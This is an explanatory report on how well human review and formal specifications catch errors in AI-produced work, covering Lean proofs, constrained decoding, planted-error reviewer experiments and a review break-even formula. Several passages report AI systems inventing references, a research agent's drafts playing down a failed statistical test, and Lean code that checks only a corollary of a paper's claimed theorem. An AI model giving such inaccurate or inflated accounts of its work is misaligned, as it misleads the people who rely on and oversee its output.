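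This is a much stronger result than a clean review, because it covers every input within the limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes those limits. The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where a test passes data to a library, and they apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error. They don't show that its output is correct, so a library that unpacked a compressed photograph into a plain grey square would still satisfy the specification if it exited normally.

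Errors like the grey square are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work and rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. A crash is wrong in nearly any program, so one definition works for all 123 libraries, but whether a grey square is wrong depends on what the photograph showed.

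### An experiment with constraints and people

Libraries and proofs are unusually exact. Social science is closer to the work people usually review, and Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested an AI doing it with and without restrictions. They had a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete research projects, from choosing a question to drafting a paper, using four datasets: a large British health database, two Chinese household surveys and a collection of population registers from the Qing dynasty.

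In 100 runs, the model worked alone and wrote its own code to prepare and analyse the data. In another 100, the model could only reason and write, while fixed, repeatable code handled the data and the statistics. A person also had to approve the research question, then the method, and finally publication. Three experts who were not told which system had produced each paper looked for critical failures, such as invented references, questions the data could not answer, and conclusions that contradicted the results.

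The failure rate fell from 72% to 16%. It fell most for the Qing registers, from 88% to 16%. The researchers had expected a large improvement there because a model's training data is unlikely to include much about that dataset.

These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the constraints, because the restricted system also had human gates. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another 80 projects on the two household surveys, switching the fixed code and the gates on and off separately, with 20 runs for each combination.

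| Share of runs with a critical failure | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code handles the data | 20% | 35% |
| The model writes the code | 45% | 70% |

Each protection helped on its own, and using both worked best, as in the letter. The fixed code alone had fewer failures than the gates alone (7 of 20 versus 9 of 20), but that difference could easily be chance.

The human gates in this experiment also differ from how organisations usually review work. At two of them, a person approved the question or the method before seeing any results, which is closer to setting limits in advance than to inspecting finished work. Only the publication decision was a review of a draft, and the experiment didn't test it separately. The researchers also didn't record how long people spent at each gate.

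They also counted it as a success when a person refused to approve a flawed paper, because the system had contained the error. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop bad papers from getting out, but the unrestricted system had nobody who could refuse, so part of its disadvantage comes from the counting rule. The rule also means that the 16% leaves out flawed projects that a person refused to approve. The method couldn't support the claim about cause and effect in 35% of the restricted runs and 69% of the unrestricted ones. By that measure the failure rate roughly halved, whereas the headline figure fell by more than three quarters. Experts who saw a refusal in the file could also have worked out which system they were judging.

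The experts classified each failed run by its most serious problem. That problem was an error in handling the data in only one failed run under each system, so the fixed code can't have helped much by preventing such errors, unless worse problems hid them. The large falls were in invented references, from 21 runs to 3, and in text that didn't match the results, from 18 to 3. Not having the model do the statistics may have made it easier to keep the text consistent with the numbers, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

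In one project, the model proposed testing whether a health insurance scheme for rural China had reduced inflammation in the body, by comparing rural and city residents before and after the scheme began. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. A fixed statistical test showed that their trends had differed before it began. The model's early drafts played this down and suggested repairs. Later rounds of criticism treated it as a reason not to publish, and the person responsible for final approval refused it. The code guaranteed that the test would run and give a correct result, but someone still had to decide that the result ruled out the conclusion.

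### When a constraint makes the work worse

A mask can also make the model's output worse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that strict formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10–30%, according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). Language models often reason better when they write out their working, because each step becomes input for the next. A format that puts the answer first makes the model generate it without that working.

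*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on hard mathematics problems, using several ways of imposing a format. The model solved 60% when it could reason freely. It solved 51% when it had to reply in JSON, a notation for labelled fields, though that drop could be due to chance. With long written instructions for a complicated JSON layout, it solved 34%. When the software forced it to answer through a function call, it solved 10%, because it filled in the fields without writing any working.

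Newer and larger models mostly avoid this loss of accuracy. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. Most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) lost accuracy when they had to produce structured output, while recent closed models lost almost none. Letting a model reason freely and then put its answer into the required format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

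Researchers disagree about the cause of the loss. *The Format Tax* found it whether or not the software enforced the format, which suggests that the request alone does harm. *Inference for Reasoning Models* attributes the loss mainly to enforcement, which led to losses of 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 percentage points in three open models. The largest was in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Because the losses vary so much, a hospital can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, and would have to test its own with the constraint on and off.

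The constraint itself may also be faulty. Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison from the 2025 work on type constraints, using the same six models. The earlier paper reported that the constraint consistently increased the share of working programs, but Biagiola and colleagues found the reverse in nearly every case. The best of the six models, Qwen-2.5-32B, solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

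They traced much of the damage to correct programs that the constraint rejected because it didn't support some features of TypeScript, the programming language they used. The real compiler accepted 4,231 of the smallest model's programs, but the constraint's checker rejected 982 of those, a false-alarm rate of 23%.

In one example, the model had to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. It began to call a function named isPalindrome before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the constraint didn't. After the model had written "is", the mask blocked "Palindrome", so the model completed the name as isNaN, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

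Biagiola and colleagues tried a simpler language, for which they could build a constraint that allowed everything valid. Constrained decoding then did better than unconstrained decoding, by between 2.5% for a large model and 54% for a small one. When they removed features from the constraint, constrained decoding did worse than unconstrained, and the share of correct answers fell by up to 97%. Their work is therefore evidence against bad constraints more than against constraints in general, although it may not be possible to build a perfect constraint for a complicated language.

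A hospital could make the same mistake with a letter. If the notes don't give a dose, an unconstrained model may write "dose unclear from the notes". A grammar that accepts only a number and a unit blocks this useful sentence and forces the model to pick a number. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can produce this kind of wrong answer in a valid format. If the designer thinks to allow "not recorded" as an answer, the model no longer has to invent a dose.

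### Seventeen million lines and a short statement

If a constraint guarantees that work meets its specification, a reviewer can check the specification instead of the work. The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take more than 500 days to read at a page a minute for eight hours a day.

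Yet a day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. These follow questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out eight days before the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Dozens of people compiled the code, and all got the same file. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, like the one Lean had earlier in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

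Another check was needed because a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. Somewhere in 17 million lines, "Riemann hypothesis" might refer to something trivial. The community wrote the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

Computers could do all of this. The remaining check was whether the statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis, and for that people had to read it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines for the whole release, which also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. The central definition takes up two of them. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. In words, it says that if the function equals zero at some number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so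 on, then the real part of *s* is ½. (These are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part.)

Even two lines can contain a mistake. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2. David Loeffler, one of the two mathematicians who wrote the definition, left out the exception for 1 when he first announced the formal statement. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function must have a value everywhere, so the definition assigns it an arbitrary one. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false. It turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

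An expert had overlooked something in a short statement, and other experts noticed when they read it closely. Few people could have done that with 17 million lines. The reviewers also had more than a year to read the statement, since *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis. Nobody had written the statement to suit this proof. The more general version has less of that protection, because three of its statements came with the release.

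Readers also have to trust the definitions behind the twenty lines. Terms such as "riemannZeta" are defined elsewhere in Mathlib, and those definitions depend on others. Experts have checked Mathlib carefully over the years, so readers can rely on their work. In newer areas of mathematics there is less to rely on. Buzzard describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by an AI, and he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most important ones.

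He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Most slips would make the statement false, and a false statement has no valid proof. But a slip can also make a statement easier to prove. If a mistaken definition excluded the difficult cases, the checker would accept a proof that never dealt with them.

### Wrong, partial and missing specifications

Buzzard gives a small example of how a specification can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. He writes this in two lines of Lean that look right and compile. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and presumably discover the mistake.

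A specification that demands too little is more dangerous, because the work still passes the check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the code had passed the checker could easily conclude that the whole paper had been checked.

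The same thing can happen with software, where people often prove that a simplified model of a program is correct and then write the program separately. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the company used proofs to find faults in the design of its blockchain, and how such a proof can miss errors if the finished code departs from the model. Proofs about the code itself avoid this gap, and one such proof exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells help with this, but Buzzard's examples support their argument.

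Some qualities have no specification. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, discusses TLA+, a language he teaches and recommends for checking the design of complex systems. It can express a rule such as "at most one traffic light is green at any time", but he reminds enthusiasts that they need a property before they can verify it. For the account of a hospital stay, a checker can only enforce a substitute, such as a minimum length or required headings, and a model can satisfy that and still write a poor letter.

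Mathematicians have the same problem. They want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, but Lean doesn't require an explanation. Torres notes that the checks on the Riemann proof show that it is correct but don't explain it.

Critics also object that writing a complete specification takes as much effort as the work itself. Succinct's experience supports them, since its engineers found it harder to write the definitions and statements that people would have to trust than to obtain the proofs. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that took more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contained, with no proof included.

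The objection is weaker where the specification is much shorter than the work. A program that sorts a list quickly can be long and complicated, but its specification only requires the output to contain the same items in the right order. Sometimes a specification already exists. Anthropic and Theorem reused fuzz tests that programmers had written for another purpose. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard.

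AI can write specifications too. ScienceToStartup summarises a test in which Claude produced arguably valid ones for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, though only 81.3% also passed the test's automatic scoring. That saves effort, but a person still has to check whether the specification matches what she wanted. The Riemann case suggests that she can do this well if the specification is short and builds on definitions others have already checked.

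A specification also doesn't have to cover everything to be worth writing. A programmer and a doctor may need several weeks to specify where 15 facts in a discharge letter come from, but the rules then apply to every letter the hospital sends, whereas a reviewer has to start again with each one. Nobody knows how to write such rules for the account of the man's stay, so the hospital still depends on the doctor who reads the draft for that part.

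## How many errors do reviewers catch, and how much good work do they spoil?

A doctor who reviews a draft summary of a hospital stay may correct an error, miss it, or change a sentence that was right. Researchers can measure how often each happens only if they know where the errors are, so they plant errors or use work with known faults. In two such experiments, from 2025 and 2026, trained professionals missed more than half of the errors.

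### Drafted replies to patients

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The doctors, from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. The average doctor missed about two thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

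Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and five of the 20 doctors caught this error.

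According to epocrates, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, so the catch rate per error was 25% to 35%. According to Medical Economics, 35% to 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, at least four doctors therefore edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of checking would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

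The simulation was small, with only four errors, and the doctors had never met the patients. A doctor who knew the child might have done better, and one with a full waiting room might have done worse. There was no comparison group writing replies from scratch, so we don't know how many doctors would have recognised the clot or the ketoacidosis without a draft. After the exercise, 75% of the participants said the drafts were safe to use.

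Radiologists showed a similar weakness in an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who had them read mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez warns that most of the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or weak designs, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in ordinary practice.

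### Counting false alarms as well

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate. They built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated their agreement with each one, also from 1 to 5.

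To plant errors, the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and asked them to verify its scores, but didn't say that anyone had tampered with them. After discarding the planted errors that an expert couldn't have verified from the video, the researchers had 26 left to compare with 80 correct scores.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, a four-point error gives the worst score to something that deserves the best, or the reverse.

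These experts had advantages over a doctor approving letters, since they had been warned, had already formed their own view, and could verify every error. But lesson quality is partly a matter of opinion. The experts' first scores agreed only moderately with one another, and a single researcher, who had also seen the AI's comments, decided which scores were correct. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be reasonable disagreements, although the detection results hardly changed when Dong and colleagues set the correct score in four other ways.

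An expert can also mark correct AI output as wrong because she lacks the relevant knowledge. In one video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, and the AI correctly flagged the mistake. All 12 experts had accepted the narrator's explanation, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A reviewer in that position who overruled the AI would introduce an error.

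The experts could revise only their own earlier scores, not the AI's. They did so in 21% of their judgements on planted errors and 17% of those on correct scores. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people often recognise a bad output without revising anything, but an expert who spotted a planted error and left her own score alone had often done the right thing. When a doctor approves an AI-drafted letter without changing it, however, any errors in it go out. The 44% is therefore the share of errors the experts noticed, and the share they would have corrected in a draft could be lower.

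### Does it matter if the work is labelled "AI"?

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether reviewers are more careful with work they believe a machine produced. Both showed some people work with an AI label and others the same work without one.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and others that an AI had. All saw a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct. The exercise deserved 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was.

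Teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly low mark if they were led to think an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. Their own marks were on average about 1.6 points from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.4 points with the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the existing mark was too generous, the AI label had no detectable effect. The teachers' marks were then about 1.8 points from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.9 with the colleague label, a difference that could easily be chance.

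Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence and so defer to a strict AI. Their data only partly support this, because the teachers rated the human colleague's ability above the AI's whether the mark was harsh or generous.

The existing mark seems to have influenced the teachers more than the label did. It was three points wrong, and teachers who corrected a colleague's harsh mark still ended up nearly 1.5 points from the fair one, even with the right and wrong answers listed in front of them. Several teachers commented that they consider a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family when they mark, so some of those who left a generous mark alone may have done so deliberately. Each teacher saw only one exercise, always with a wrong mark, so the experiment didn't measure how often teachers change correct marks.

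Programmers looked longer at code when it was labelled as AI-generated. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files of code. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools became available, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

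The label increased the time people spent looking at longer or more complicated passages. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, but the label made no real difference on very short passages. Their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length as before, which suggests they weren't reading it in finer detail. Many participants said afterwards that they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they took longer.

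This is evidence that people don't just approve AI-labelled work without checking it, but Khojah and colleagues did not count how many faults participants found. They put faults in the code to make the task realistic, and told participants that nobody would assess their performance. They cite earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues, in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs, so the extra time may help. But some of that time may have been spent reading the label, which included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the instruction in their review, and some of them went back and forth between it and the code, which takes time whoever wrote the code.

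The two experiments don't contradict each other, because a reviewer can look longer at something because it came from an AI and still leave its errors in place. Neither experiment gives reason to expect that labelling work as AI-generated will, on its own, make reviewers catch more errors.

### Dictated notes

The evidence for review looks much better in medical dictation. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, write that human review of notes made by speech-recognition software reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures, from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, are the shares of notes with at least one such error.

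Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. They made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with three versions of the note: the dictation software's raw text, the text after a professional medical transcriptionist had corrected it, and the final version that the doctor had reviewed and signed. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly.

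| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text from the software | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then reduced the remainder by 49%. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed. But an organisation that has only doctors check its drafts can't cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence of what those doctors will achieve.

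Transcriptionists edit text for a living, and they could compare it with the recording. Many of the software's mistakes were also conspicuous, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial high resolution anoscopy", and "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 days". Modern language models rarely produce such nonsense. But the dictation software also made less obvious errors. One doctor had ordered oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

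Some doctors may not have read their notes at all. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The 49% reduction is therefore probably an average across careful reviewers, who did better than that, and doctors who signed without reading.

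Even the researchers had difficulty finding every error. Two of them independently marked up the same 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor, however.

Clinicians also make substantive edits to the drafts of newer systems, which listen to a consultation and write the note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they frequently revise names, doses and details of tests, where a small change can alter the meaning. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors that included 141 users of such systems, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor. These doctors are clearly catching some errors, but a survey can count only the ones they notice. If they notice half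 of the faulty documents, the true share with errors is between 20% and 60%.

### The point at which review does harm

A reviewer can fix wrong items but also spoil right ones, so whether she improves a batch depends on how good it was to begin with. Suppose a share *p* of the items is right before she sees them. She catches and fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones.

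The wrong items make up 1 − *p* of the batch, so she fixes *c*(1 − *p*) of it. She spoils *fp*. Review increases the number of correct items only if she fixes more than she spoils:

*fp* < *c*(1 − *p*), or *f* < *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The same condition is equivalent to *p* < *c*/(*c* + *f*), so review stops helping when accuracy reaches *c*/(*c* + *f*). With the rates from EduPanel, *c* = 0.44 and *f* = 0.10, that limit is 0.44/0.54, or about 0.81. The table applies those rates to 100 items.

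| Correct before review | Errors fixed | Correct items spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.0 | 5.0 | 67.0 |
| 70 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 76.2 |
| 80 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 80.8 |
| 90 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 85.4 |
| 95 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 87.7 |

As the drafts improve, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct work to spoil. A reviewer who raises the number of correct items in a batch from 50 to 67 is doing valuable work. If the organisation then buys a better model, the same reviewer, with the same skill, can reduce the number of correct items from 95 to below 88.

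The calculation assumes that every flag leads to a change, that every change to a correct item makes it wrong, and that she fixes every error she catches. Real reviewers can do better or worse than this. If she looks up each flagged item and drops four out of five false alarms, *f* falls to 0.02 and review keeps helping until the drafts are 96% correct. If she drops none of them and fixes only three quarters of the errors she catches, the limit falls to 77%. Supporting evidence can lower *f*, because a doctor who doubts a correct dose is less likely to change it if she can see the line from the drug chart.

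The formula also gives equal weight to fixing an error and spoiling a good item. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled item, the condition becomes *p* < 10*c*/(10*c* + *f*), and at EduPanel's rates review is worthwhile until 98% of the drafts are correct. This weighting may suit Biro's replies to patients, where a missed clot can kill and an unnecessary edit may only make a reply clumsier.

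Biro's doctors each caught about 1.3 of the four errors on average. If all errors count equally, a doctor who caught that many but spoiled two of the 14 good drafts would have sent out more faulty replies than if she had sent all 18 unread.

Experiments with planted errors can make reviewers look more useful than they would be in practice, because the test material usually contains more errors than ordinary work. In the EduPanel comparison, a quarter of the scores were wrong, and experts who acted on every flag would have fixed about 11 items in every 100 and spoiled 8. But the AI's real accuracy was higher. Of the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, 80 (93%) were within a point of the correct one. At that accuracy, the same experts would have fixed about 3 items in every 100 and spoiled 9.

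Hospital reports show a similar difference between tests and practice. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 consecutive reports, a rate of 14.6%, which was lower than in the test sets, where errors had been inserted deliberately. On work with that many errors, a reviewer with EduPanel's rates would do slightly more harm than good. She would still look useful on the test sets if enough of their items were wrong.

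The 81% figure is not a general limit. The dictated notes were already far more accurate than that when they reached the doctors, with 461 errors of all kinds in about 110,000 words. If the doctors had spoiled one correct word in 200, they would have added about 550 errors, more than there were to fix. Instead, the total fell to 328. Proofreaders leave almost every word alone and change only what they can see is wrong, so their *f* is tiny, whereas experts judging a lesson can find a reason to disagree with almost any score. A reviewer can therefore improve very accurate work if she can tell an error from something she would merely have written differently.

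### Do people hold good models back?

If the break-even point exists, people should improve the work of weak models and damage the work of strong ones. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found this pattern in an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant was randomly assigned to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. The tasks, such as analysing a statistical test or evaluating supplier contracts, took 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more raised the participant's pay from $15 to $30.

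Merali also had the models do some of the analysis and writing tasks alone, but none that required other software. On these tasks, people without AI scored 3.52 on average and people with AI scored 4.34. The weakest models alone scored about 3.3 to 3.7, and the best scored more than 6. People with AI scored near 4.35 whichever model they used, which was up to one point above what the weakest models scored alone and more than a point and a half below what the best models did.

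The formula helps show how odd a flat line is. After review, the share of correct items is *p*(1 − *f*) + *c*(1 − *p*), which equals *c* + *p*(1 − *c* − *f*). With EduPanel's rates this is 0.44 + 0.46*p*, so drafts that are 10 percentage points better yield final work that is 4.6 points better. The line is flat only if *c* and *f* add to 1. The result is then equally likely to be right whether the draft was right or wrong, as if the reviewer had ignored the draft and done the work herself.

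Merali's participants scored well above the people who had no AI, so they can't simply have ignored it, but they got no more from a better model. Merali explains this by saying that people pull work towards their own standard, and can improve an output only if it isn't much better than what they could do themselves. The participants don't seem to have done this on purpose, because many of those with the strongest models could have doubled their pay by handing in the model's answer unchanged.

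The experiment can't show how much good work participants spoiled, because they could use the chatbot as they liked rather than having to review a finished draft. Someone who asked it for two facts and wrote the report herself never saw the answer that would have scored 6. On average, participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5, so many of them probably did part of the work without it. Grades out of 7 also can't be converted into shares of right and wrong items. The general pattern of the results fits the break-even, but the results don't confirm its value of 81%.

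People don't always cancel out the gains from better models, either. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, in which grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Professional translators may be better at recognising a good translation than managers are at recognising a good analysis, but the two trials don't test this.

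Medicine has examples of both outcomes. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two people read each scan. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. The trial is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together, but we can't tell from it how much the people contributed by correcting the AI, because no group of women had an AI reading alone.

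*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them and their own readings as independent evidence, although the two overlap. The paper concludes that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

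The radiologists did improve when they received information about the patient that the AI didn't have. A doctor who has treated the patient has a similar advantage when she reviews a draft letter.

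## Which errors get past reviewers?

A doctor who knows the patient may spot a wrong statement that a stranger would accept, but this knowledge helps more with some errors than with others. The doctors at the children's emergency department caught far more unsupported additions than wrongly expanded abbreviations. Whether a reviewer notices an error depends largely on what she has to do to find it. She may only need to read attentively, or she may have to open another document, think of something that isn't on the page, or wait until somebody uses the work.

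| Where the error shows | What the reviewer has to do | Example from the letter for the man with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| In the text | Read attentively | Ramipril appears as stopped in one paragraph and as a current tablet in another |
| Against a source | Open the drug chart | The dose of amoxicillin is 250 mg in the letter and 500 mg on the chart |
| Against knowledge of what belongs there | Ask what a letter like this needs | The kidney test is missing |
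| In use | Try the work out, or wait | The family doctor should test his kidneys within a week, but receives the letter after ten days |

### Errors that show in the text

Some errors are too strange to miss. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch notes drafted by a tool that listens to consultations. The stomach medicine pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol became a report that the patient was having no fun. Another draft from the same heart clinic advised continuing chemotherapy, though the patient had only talked about having had cancer.

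People catch errors like these fairly well. Many of the mistakes in the dictated notes from 2016 were of this sort, and transcriptionists removed most of the clinically significant ones.

Whether an error looks strange depends on the reader, though. O'Kane and colleagues mention speech software that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice the mistake, but a patient's parent might accept it. O'Kane and colleagues also warn about confusing LR6 with LL6, the first molars on the lower right and lower left. Most people have both teeth, so even an orthodontist may need to check the chart to see that the letter names the wrong one.

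### Errors that show only against a source

In Kornblith's test of emergency summaries, GPT-4 reported a positive result for an eye-movement examination that doctors use on dizzy patients, when the result was actually negative. Elsewhere it invented follow-up appointments with specialists. These errors read like ordinary sentences in an emergency summary, so a reviewer can find them only by opening the original note or remembering the patient.

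Checking a draft against memory can work well. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency doctors in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edit AI drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed them, and the least experienced left them in. But this was a single error, and unlike most reviewers, the doctors had written up the same patient themselves that day.

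In a much larger test, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers with publication databases. Some references failed to match even before language models came into wide use, for example because of odd formatting, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

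Invented references often get past reviewers, even though anyone can check in a minute whether a paper exists. An estimated 78.8% of them got past the moderators of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Checking reference lists isn't those moderators' job, but journals have editors and peer reviewers. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 papers from a similar site for biology to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

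Most papers with invented references contain a few among many real ones, so a reader who looks up two or three will usually find real ones. The invented references also have plausible author names. When one credited a real researcher, that person had on average published 68.8% more than the people credited in comparable real references.

Invented references differ from real ones in small ways. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), they list fewer authors, 1.81 on average. A program given only the text of one real and one invented reference can pick out the invented one about 88% of the time. But a person reading down a list is unlikely to suspect a reference because it has two authors.

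### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which a judge or opponent can look up. The best-known failure to check such citations is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find decisions that would help and relied on them in a brief.

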